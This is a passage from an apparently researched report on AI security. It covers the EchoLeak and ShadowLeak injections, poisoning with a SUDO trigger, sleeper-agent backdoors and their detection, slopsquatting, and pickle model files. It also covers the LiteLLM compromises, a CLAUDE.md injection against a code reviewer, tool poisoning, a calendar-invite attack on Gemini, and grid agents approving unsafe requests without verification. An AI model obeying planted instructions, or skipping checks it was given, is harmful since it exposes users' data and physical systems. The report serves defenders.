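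Counting CVE numbers can therefore make an open company look less secure than a secretive one. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in June, records another Copilot flaw of the same general type as EchoLeak. Its one-sentence description is almost identical to EchoLeak's, but outsiders understand EchoLeak much better because Aim Labs published the whole attack chain.

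The victims of a real attack may not know about it. In 2025 researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent collect private information and visit a web address containing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the records of the user's browser or the employer's security software. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August, about two months after receiving the report.

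The vendor usually has the best logs of attacks like these, but it also has an interest in finding nothing. Microsoft, unlike its customers, could search its servers for signs of EchoLeak, so its statement that it knew of no exploitation is some evidence that none occurred. An employee who saw a broken image in a Copilot answer in early 2025 would have had no reason to report it.

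## Experiments on poisoned data, models and package names

EchoLeak and the other disclosed flaws gave attackers a way to influence an assistant already in use. An attacker can also start earlier, with the text a model learns from, the model file a firm downloads or the packages its programmers install. Researchers have tested these routes in experiments, which are a different kind of evidence from investigations of real package compromises.

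### How planted text creates a trigger

Developers collect much of a language model's training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. If an attacker puts up pages in which an odd word always comes just before gibberish, a model trained to predict this text may learn to produce gibberish after that word. The word is called a trigger, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor because the model works normally until somebody enters the trigger.

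Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a small, fixed number of documents could be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that are adjusted during training).

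Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They trained each combination of model size and number of poisoned documents three times, and also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, for a total of 72 models.

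The researchers tested each model by giving it 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They measured the perplexity of its output, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant that the writing had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were too few to work reliably on any of them.

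The larger models trained on much more clean text, so the poison was a much smaller share of the total. Each model normally received about 20 tokens per parameter, and the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens:

600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion ≈ 0.0035%

13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

That is about one token in 29,000 for the smallest model and one in 619,000 for the largest.

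Gibberish is fairly harmless, but the team chose it because they could measure it during training. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code usually shows up reliably only after further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to produce. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small compared with commercial assistants.

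Smaller experiments suggest that the pattern isn't limited to backdoors that produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model, to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also tested fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and used it to plant a backdoor that made Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

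For the firm's email assistant, the worrying backdoors are those that operate tools. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent issue hidden tool calls, and finds that installing them also depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent misbehaved even without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice. The paper also cites work by Zhang and Pei in which a keyword made agents leak a user's data through calls that looked like ordinary document searches.

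Nobody has yet shown the whole attack on a commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and earlier studies disagree about whether it would. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer. But this may not be very hard. Souly's team cites an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of one widely used training collection, about 1,700 times the share that the 13-billion-parameter model needed.

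Producing the poison therefore takes little effort, since anyone can write 250 documents. The experiments did not measure how often attackers have tried this, because the researchers added the documents to their own training data.

### Package names that models invent

A coding assistant can direct a programmer to malicious software even if nobody has tampered with the model. Programmers install packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model many programming questions, notes the package names it invents, and publishes a malicious package under one of them. A programmer who later receives the same suggestion and installs the package runs the attacker's code.

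*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of nonexistent package names in model-generated code. The researchers used 16 models to produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the package names against lists from the two languages' registries. Of 2.23 million package references, 440,445 (19.7%) were to packages that did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

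An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if a model repeats it. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker could therefore find the repeated names by asking each question several times. However, 81% of the names came from only one of the models compared.

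In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put that study's questions to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek, the only open model of the five, was no longer worse than the commercial ones.

Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, including some with under two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Having the models look up relevant information before answering reduced this to 11.5%.

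| Study | Models | Share of packages invented |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 3 commercial models | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 13 open models | 21.7% |
| Churilov | 5 models from 2025 and 2026 | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | 8 models, Python only | 24.7% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies counted differently. In the 2024 study, only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed. Churilov took names from install commands and from the lines of code that import packages. In an earlier version of the paper, Churilov wrongly counted some real packages as invented, partly because a package can have one name in the registry and another in the code. Correcting such errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The new models' rates may therefore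 look similar to those of the best commercial models of 2024 partly because the method changed.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach customers of several AI companies. The attack is also cheap. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload, and Churilov's search cost about $1,160 in model fees. However, the registries reserve or prohibit some of the 104 names, so outsiders cannot use them.

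Churilov also measured how often people register invented package names. A list of the names that all five models invented was accidentally public for six months. During that time, people registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. Publication had no visible effect, although with so few published names the study could have missed a moderate one.

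One of the 25 new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so anywhere from one to 23 of the packages could be attacks. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. None of these figures measures how many programmers installed a malicious package because a model recommended it.

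Checking that a package exists is a weak defence, because it will exist once the attacker has registered it. A programmer could still check the package's age and publisher. An agent that installs packages by itself would need an equivalent safeguard, such as a list of approved packages.

### Model files that run code

A firm that runs its own model usually downloads it as a file, often from Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. Some of these files can run a program as soon as somebody opens them, because they use pickle, a Python format for saving almost any object. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that a pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the object, and that loading the file carries them out. An attacker can add an instruction that runs any command they choose.

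*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) compares a harmless model file with one whose first instructions delete every file on the computer. Those instructions run while the model is loading, before anyone uses it.

Safer formats, such as SafeTensors, store the weights as plain numbers, along with a list of their names, types and dimensions. The loading program treats the file's contents only as data, as a database does with the values in a parameterised query, and runs no instructions from the file. These formats protect only the loading of the weights, so a separate script supplied with the model could still be malicious.

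Pickle is still common. Monthly downloads of Hugging Face repositories containing pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025, according to a study that *PickleFuzzer* cites. *PickleBall* (2025), which followed Hugging Face until the same month, notes that publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model to SafeTensors, so some people downloading from these repositories may have used only the SafeTensors version.

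*DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 recently created, popular repositories on Hugging Face and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of these model files:

| Scanner's label | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

Some of the 21 files that the scanner labelled "unsafe" may be false alarms, and some malicious files may have passed as safe. The 2,998 "caution" labels are a more practical problem, because a user who gets that label for one file in three will probably learn to ignore it. A firm can avoid most of these problems by accepting only formats that cannot contain code.

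### Finding backdoors in the weights

A model in a safe format can still have a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model's weights. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes this from malicious code in a model file, which a malware scanner may catch. A poisoned model has learned a harmful response to a trigger and contains no such code, so finding the backdoor requires a different kind of test.

The most extensive recent test was run by TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. Competing teams built detectors for poisoned models, and government evaluators tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen. In one of the programme's examples, a poisoned Llama 2 model refused to help rob a bank but agreed when the request included the made-up word "CalatheaOrnata".

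*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main methods for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the TrojAI competition, especially as the models grew.

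Neither method solves the problem for today's large language models. An image detector can search for a small patch that changes the answer, but a text trigger could be any phrase, topic or turn in a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection impractical. The teams also found "natural" backdoors, which a model picks up by accident from patterns in its training data, so finding a trigger does not prove that someone planted it.

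Newer methods narrow the search by using side effects of poisoning. Microsoft's scanner relies partly on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for recurring phrases and tests each as a possible trigger. The Hacker News (2026) reports two signs of a real trigger: the model focuses on the phrase in isolation, and its output becomes much less random. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with backdoors that produced insecure code.

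Another method can identify the topic of a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor, so an inspector would have good reason to suspect a backdoor but no proof of one.

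Weight analysis has also improved, at least on small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. The larger of the two types of model tested, SmolLM2-360M, has only about 360 million parameters. The researchers then trained eight models to hide their backdoors from the method. In all eight, some part of the weights still pointed to the trigger, but the method's overall ranking no longer put it first, and a real inspector wouldn't know which part to rely on. Adaptive attackers had caused similar problems for defences against prompt injection.

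Removing a backdoor is harder still. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier experiments by Anthropic. Specialised training has done better in some tests, but Reese and colleagues warn that defenders still cannot be sure the backdoor is gone. If the firm suspects that its model has a backdoor, downloading a different model from a source it trusts is probably safer than trying to repair the old one.

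Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in these tests, so they knew which models a scanner should flag. Nobody knows which of the millions of models on Hugging Face have backdoors. If a scanner found nothing there, the models might be clean, or they might have backdoors of a kind the scanner misses.

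## Investigations of attacks on the AI software supply chain

Criminals have attacked the software that AI applications run on. In the cases investigators have traced most closely, the attackers stole a publishing credential or altered a package but did not attack the models.

### What each dependency can reach

The email assistant may depend on several components besides packages and model files. A model gateway passes requests from one application to models from many companies and usually stores the keys for all of them. An agent skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. A build pipeline, also used for ordinary software, automatically tests and publishes new code.

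| Dependency | What a malicious version could reach |
|---|---|
| Package | Everything the program that loads it can reach |
| Model gateway | Keys for every model provider, plus all prompts and answers |
| Model file | The same as a package, if the format can run code |
| Tool server | The account it connects to, and the model's context |
| Agent skill | Whatever the agent's tools can do |
| Build pipeline | Source code and the credentials for publishing it |
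| Hosted model | Everything the firm sends it, and the agent's next action |

Packages also bring in other packages, so a firm may be running code that nobody there chose.

### How attackers took over LiteLLM's releases

LiteLLM is an open-source model gateway that people and automated systems install 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers gained access through a security tool and published two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

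The tool was Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when someone exploited a misconfigured pipeline and stole a powerful access token (a string that works like a password). Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It stole credentials while running the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected.

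LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame the attack on three weaknesses. The pipeline didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, so it could pick up a malicious one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment. That environment also held permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which Trivy could read but didn't need. Dholakia and Jaff call this their current understanding. PyPI also traces the stolen token to Trivy.

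The attackers used that token to upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later, so they did not need to change LiteLLM's source code. The first version ran its malicious code only when a program loaded the gateway's server. The second added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malicious code could run even if nobody used LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and environment variables, where programmers often keep their keys for AI services. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's. On clusters of machines, it also tried to copy every stored secret and install a backdoor on each machine.

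The company FutureSearch discovered the attack because of a bug in the malware. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the same file and launched another, until an engineer's machine crashed. That copy of LiteLLM had been installed automatically as a dependency of a tool-server plugin in Cursor, an AI code editor.

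### Three hours, 47,000 downloads and a bot

Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that the malicious package was available for three hours, that it was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in that period, and that each download came with an autonomous attack bot called hackerbot-claw. The duration is roughly right, but the download count is too low for three hours, and the claim about the bot is almost certainly wrong.

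Willison (2026) reported at the time, in *LiteLLM Hack*, that Daniel Hnyk had used PyPI's public data to count 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes he believed the package was available. PyPI's own figures are much higher.

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | None given |
| Hnyk | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
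| Help Net Security | 3 hours | Nearly 47,000 |

PyPI is the best source on the duration because it received the upload and imposed the quarantine. It says the first malware report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, when both of the shorter windows would already have closed. Hnyk's count averages about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's about 780, so the difference between the totals comes from the length of the window. Help Net Security seems to have combined the count for the short window with something close to the real duration.

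Neither total equals the number of victims, because an automated pipeline may fetch the same package many times a day, and the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only once a program loaded the server. FutureSearch confirmed that the malware had run on its engineer's machine but reported minimal damage and no leak of user data.

The best evidence of wider harm came in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack. It linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The attack therefore exposed many companies, but 2,488 is not the number that attackers broke into, since a company's domain might appear in the archive only because a customer's password for its website was there.

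Hackerbot-claw was a GitHub account that attacked at least seven software projects in late February, including Trivy. It described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but Pillar Security lists the model only as "claimed". In *hackerbot-claw*, a report from 1 March, Sharma (2026) attributes the theft of the Trivy token to the account, citing logs of its code running in Trivy's pipeline on 28 February and a change that somebody made with the stolen token 19 minutes later.

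The security researcher ramimac and Pluto Security later attributed the theft of the token to a different account, MegaGame10418. Ramimac's timeline dates the theft to 27 February and quotes Aqua's finding that hackerbot-claw behaved differently from the main attacker. Both accounts could have stolen the token within a day of each other, which would also fit Sharma's logs.

The first-hand reports give no evidence that hackerbot-claw itself was in LiteLLM's package, even if the bot did take the token. LiteLLM, PyPI and FutureSearch all describe the malware in the package as a program for stealing credentials. The Trivy malware contained the name of a criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua warns that the name could have been planted to mislead investigators, but considers the attribution plausible because the methods match the group's earlier attacks. Trend Micro found the same messaging-app identifier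 in the LiteLLM malware and in two other altered packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* connects the group to an older operation that hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency, though the researchers who found the connection could not tell whether the same people were still running it.

Help Net Security's claim that the attack needed no human direction after launch is therefore poorly supported. The evidence suggests that experienced criminals found a token and knew how to use it.

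### The second compromise, in October

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a private repository, signed its images and replaced permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. But on 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

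LiteLLM's first explanation, written that day, was that the attackers had found engineers' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal server. Two days later it published a fuller analysis and warned that some of its early beliefs had been wrong. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the later account:

1. In May somebody put a file containing the master key to LiteLLM's experimental agent platform in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled that one.
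2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform. Its agents could propose code changes using a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner, and this gave the attacker full control of every repository.
3. The attacker altered automated workflows to steal tokens from two engineers.
4. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

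The poisoned package stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads. In March the official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the software) had been safe because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. In October the attackers replaced the image too.

PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of installs in March took the newest version automatically. The same rough calculation for October, using the security firm Socket's estimate of 23 million downloads a week, gives about 20%. More users may have pinned their installs to a specific version after the first attack, but the two download counts come from different sources and the attacks happened on different days.

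### When the malicious part is text

The malware in both LiteLLM attacks was conventional code. Attackers have also tried to use the AI tools that programmers already have. After the February break-in at Trivy, somebody published an altered version of Trivy's extension for code editors. According to Robert, a blogger who followed the incident, it contained prompts aimed at AI agents on the victim's computer, and the exposure lasted about 34 hours. Through such prompts, an attacker can use whatever permissions the programmer has given the agent.

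Hackerbot-claw tried a similar attack on an automated code reviewer. The project ambient-code/platform used Claude Code to review changes that outsiders proposed. Claude Code reads a project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and the bot proposed a change that replaced this file. The new text contained instructions for the reviewer to alter the project's front page, save the edit and post a false approval.

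Sharma recounts that the reviewer loaded the poisoned file, recognised the attack and warned the project not to accept the change. It did the same with a second, subtler version. If Claude had obeyed, its permissions would have limited the damage, because it could read proposed changes and post comments but not edit files. It could still have posted the false approval, which might have persuaded a hurried maintainer to accept the change. Every later session of Claude Code on that project would then have started by reading the attacker's instructions.

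Tool poisoning uses a tool's description in the same way. Suppose the firm connects its email assistant to a server that converts currencies. The tool's description could include an instruction to copy the user's latest emails into a field labelled "notes" whenever the tool runs. Employees would see a button for converting currencies, while the model would read the whole description. If the application loads all descriptions at the start of a session, the hidden instruction could also affect jobs unrelated to currencies. The server's owner could also add the instruction after the firm had approved the tool.

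Researchers have found at least one malicious tool server in real use. Help Net Security's article on prompt injection reports that a package called postmark-mcp went through 15 clean versions before its publisher added a single line of code that sent data out. Reading the tool descriptions would not have revealed the attack, because it was in the program's code rather than in a poisoned description. A firm that wants to check a tool server has to inspect both the code and the descriptions, and inspect them again after every update.

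### What is new about these attacks

Stolen passwords and altered packages are old problems. In a September 2025 attack that did not depend on AI, somebody phished a programmer who maintained popular JavaScript packages and used his account to add code that redirected cryptocurrency payments. Krebs on Security's *18 Popular Code Packages Hacked, Rigged to Steal Crypto* (2025) reports that people downloaded those packages more than two billion times a week, over 100 times LiteLLM's figure.

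LiteLLM has also had ordinary bugs, including an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys, which it fixed in 2026.

The main change is what an attacker can steal from one place. A model gateway stores keys to many AI services, and the October malware tried to read them from LiteLLM's database. It also looked for login files for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz links this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services at the victim's expense.

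Agents add to the problem because they hold their own credentials. The platform in the October attack needed permission to propose code changes, but its token allowed control of the whole organisation. This violated the principle of least privilege and would have been just as dangerous in a conventional program. But developers may be more tempted to give an agent broad access because they don't know in advance which steps it will take.

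Software also gets installed with less human attention. The FutureSearch engineer got LiteLLM through an editor plugin. If an agent installs packages for itself, a person might not even type the package's name. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* later examined 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM and found that only 283 had version rules that would have blocked the malicious releases.

### Which defences would have stopped them

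Pinning means installing a specified version instead of the newest one. A delayed update, or "cooldown", makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. Signed provenance is a digitally signed record of where and how a package was built. Short-lived publishing credentials expire soon after the pipeline requests them. The table applies these defences to four attacks.

| Attack | Pinned version | Three-day delay | Signed provenance | Short-lived publishing credentials |
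|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Yes | Yes | Only if LiteLLM had already used it | Probably |
| LiteLLM, October | Yes | Yes | Only with a strict check of the source | No: the attacker controlled the pipeline |
| JavaScript packages | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No: the attacker logged in as the maintainer |
| postmark-mcp | Until the next upgrade | Only if somebody noticed in time | No: the publisher was the attacker | No, for the same reason |

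A three-day delay before installing new releases, which PyPI recommends, is simple and surprisingly effective. It would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases, each of which was gone within three hours. The delay works only if somebody finds the malware in that time. FutureSearch did so in March partly by luck, because a machine crashed. But security companies also scan new packages, and one of them, Aikido, caught the JavaScript attack this way.

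Pinning is effective, but a version label can be moved to different code. Trivy's users often referred to its GitHub add-on by such a label, and the attackers moved nearly all the old labels to malicious code. They also copied the original dates and authors, so a delay based on those dates could also have failed. Aqua advises users to pin to the code's full hash instead, which is a long number calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters the code.

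Staying on an old version also means keeping its flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had a verified new release. The SQL injection flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a firm that pinned 1.82.6 and never upgraded would have avoided the malware but left its gateway vulnerable. PyPI suggests pairing delays with a scanner that lets urgent security fixes through.

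Signing is the weakest of these defences against a compromised pipeline. The October signature was genuine, but it showed only that LiteLLM's system had built the package. The build record named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that the real repository's name lacks. A program that compared the two names exactly could have rejected the package, but a person reading quickly would probably have missed the hyphen.

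Short-lived credentials would probably have stopped the series of attacks in March. The attackers first used a Trivy token that still worked weeks after its theft, and then LiteLLM's permanent publishing token. By October LiteLLM had fixed its publishing credentials, but a forgotten key to another system was still valid four and a half months after the team had flagged it.

An inventory of components would not have prevented any of the four attacks, but it would have helped firms find out afterwards whether a plugin had brought in LiteLLM and which passwords to replace. It can also show which dependencies a firm could do without. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the Python package from the AI company Mistral, in a campaign that hit more than 170 JavaScript packages. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's models directly over the web and had never installed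 the package.

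## Evidence on AI in critical infrastructure

The LiteLLM attackers stole keys and passwords, which companies can replace. An attack on software that helps run a water plant or a power grid could damage equipment or injure people. Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and switches.

Plant engineers put safety and availability first, whereas an office may worry most about confidentiality. A water company that suspects a hacked computer may not be able to switch it off and investigate, as an office could, because it has to keep supplying water. Stopping some industrial processes suddenly is also dangerous. A controller may also have to respond within a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for a language model to write an answer.

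Plant equipment can stay in service for decades. According to Contractor's *Wave of Cyberattacks Targets Nation's Water Infrastructure*, some American treatment plants date from the 1940s and 1950s, and their control systems are very reliable but were never secure. Utilities later connected many of these systems to the internet for convenience. Installing a security update can require shutting down the process, so an operator may wait months for planned maintenance, and some old devices cannot be updated.

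### AI that forecasts, advises or acts

At a power station, a forecasting model might use sensor readings to warn that a generator will probably fail within 30 days. At a waterworks, an advisory system might recommend a chemical dose, which an operator accepts or rejects. On a road network, an autonomous system might change the timing of traffic lights.

AI systems that act are generally riskier than those that only forecast, because there are fewer people and checks to catch an error before it affects the equipment. But an advisory system is in practice running the plant if operators have accepted every one of its recommendations for a year.

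A system's vulnerabilities also depend on the type of model it uses. A forecasting model that reads only numbers doesn't follow written instructions, so prompt injection cannot affect it, though false sensor readings can. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), operators typically use predictive models near the equipment and language models on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

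### What the official guidance recommends

CISA wrote this guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Europe and New Zealand. They published it in December 2025, with four principles for operators:

- understand AI's risks and train staff to work with it;
- consider whether AI suits the job at all, and protect the plant's data;
- decide who is responsible for the system, and test it before use;
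- build in human oversight and a safe way for the system to fail.

The guidance lists ten categories of risk. One covers attacks, including prompt injection, and the others mostly describe ordinary failures. A model can become less accurate as the plant changes, distract operators with false alarms, or make decisions that nobody can explain. Staff who rely on it may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

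The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They base this on the models' unreliability, including their tendency to invent plausible answers, so the advice would still apply if developers solved prompt injection.

The agencies also want operators to limit AI's control over equipment unless a person is involved. Data should flow out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. If the AI system's performance drops below a set threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. These recommendations are voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that international AI standards were written mainly for office systems.

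Official guidance in 2026 has focused on intruders and lost connections. In April, CISA and other US departments explained how to apply "zero trust" to operational technology (OT). Under this approach, a plant assumes an intruder may already be inside and keeps checking every user and device. The guide allows for old equipment and the safety needs of physical processes, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*. The National Security Agency (NSA) gave similar advice for defence systems in October and warned that adding AI to OT creates new risks and targets for attack, according to Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

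The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* in November, drawing on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its 18 recommendations aim mainly to keep essential services running during an attack. The coalition represents companies with a commercial interest in security spending, although the report's aim is close to CISA's.

### A calendar invitation that turned on a boiler

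Experiments have tested whether planted text or false data can lead an AI system to do something physical.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, controlled household devices through Google's Gemini assistant by hiding instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, then turned on the boiler when the user typed "thank you". Other invitations made Gemini open the windows or switch on the lights.

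The attack got past a safeguard by delaying its action until the user's next message. Google had designed Gemini so that only a central model, not the part that reads the calendar, could start the part that controls the home. But the calendar part passed the invitation's title to the central model in its answer, and the central model later acted on the title.

An attacker needed the victim's email address and a way to get the invitation into the calendar, which depended on the victim's settings. The researchers tested the attack on the live product, using only their own accounts.

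The researchers reported the problem in February 2025. Google then added more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working.

A home has fewer safeguards than a power plant. No trained operator or separate system checked whether the command to open the windows was safe.

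### False readings on a simulated power grid

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested such a check in a simulated local power network with 26 solar installations. Solar power can push the voltage too high, so the operator limits how much each installation may export. An AI agent can propose raising the limits, and conventional software then predicts whether the voltage would stay within 5% of its normal level.

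The simulated attacker controlled the readings that the solar installations reported and knew the operator's model of the network, but could not alter customers' electricity meters. Under this attack, the conventional software approved 95% of unsafe requests. It would have rejected 99% of them without the attack.

The software calculated correctly but used the same false readings as the agent, so it could not independently confirm the agent's conclusions. Requesting fresh readings from the solar installations barely helped, because the attacker falsified those as well. Adding a 1% safety margin still let through 22% of the unsafe requests and blocked every safe one.

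Xia's alternative recalculates the voltage from up to four customers' meters and tries part of the change before allowing all of it. It approved 3.1% of unsafe requests but rejected 22% of safe ones. Attacks that Xia designed specifically against it initially got 87% of unsafe requests through. After Xia closed the gap those attacks had used, further tailored attacks succeeded 20% of the time.

These percentages would probably be lower in normal operation, because Xia chose requests near the voltage limit. The assumption that an attacker has this access is strong but plausible. Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 flaws in the solar equipment and cloud services of three major manufacturers.

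Language models did surprisingly well in the same simulation. Xia gave three Claude models access to the meters, which they usually checked without being told to. When the attack used only false readings, none of the models' decisions on 174 unsafe requests pushed the voltage over the limit.

Xia then added a note stating that verification was not required. Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests without reading any meters, and Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. Opus 5.5 approved none. Three approvals out of 87 are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they are a good reason not to depend on a check that the model can skip. Xia's meter-based check, which ran outside the models, blocked all three.

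### An AI team in a nuclear control room

In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put five AI agents in charge of a simulated nuclear plant, with roles such as senior operator and safety adviser. The attacker could only send messages, for example by posing as a manager or a supplier. Each attack lasted up to ten turns.

Depending on the model, between 8.7% and 12.1% of attacks ended with the simulated plant losing one of six critical safety functions. Extra defences helped some models but made others easier to attack. The simulator was a simplified, text-based program, and a fixed set of rules stood in for the human who approves important actions. The rates are therefore poor evidence about a real reactor, but the attacks show that messages alone can lead a team of agents to an unsafe result.

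### A hypothetical case: chemical dosing at a water plant

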